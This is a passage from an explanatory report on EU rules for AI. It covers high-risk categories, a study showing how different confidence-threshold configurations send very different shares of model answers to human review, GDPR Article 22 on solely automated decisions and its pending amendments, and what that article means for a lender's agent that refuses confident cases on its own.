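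The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It probably doesn't include the firm's coding agent, but it would probably include an agent that ranked the firm's job applicants.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, examined 18 EU documents and found that they require providers to test their systems but leave them important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds. Yorke also had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister by topic, using eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy ranged only from 68% to 70%, but a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41% in another. The scores came from the model's word probabilities, and in some configurations the method read them before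 the model had reached its final answer. A company could therefore report the same threshold and nearly the same accuracy as another company while sending far fewer answers to human review.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

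The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi wrote that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the Council had agreed its position, but negotiations could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in early December.

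Routing by confidence can conflict with this rule. If a lender's agent refuses applications by itself when it is at least 95% confident and sends the rest to an employee, no person decides the confident refusals. Unless an exception applies, the lender needs a person to decide those too, even if the agent is almost always right.
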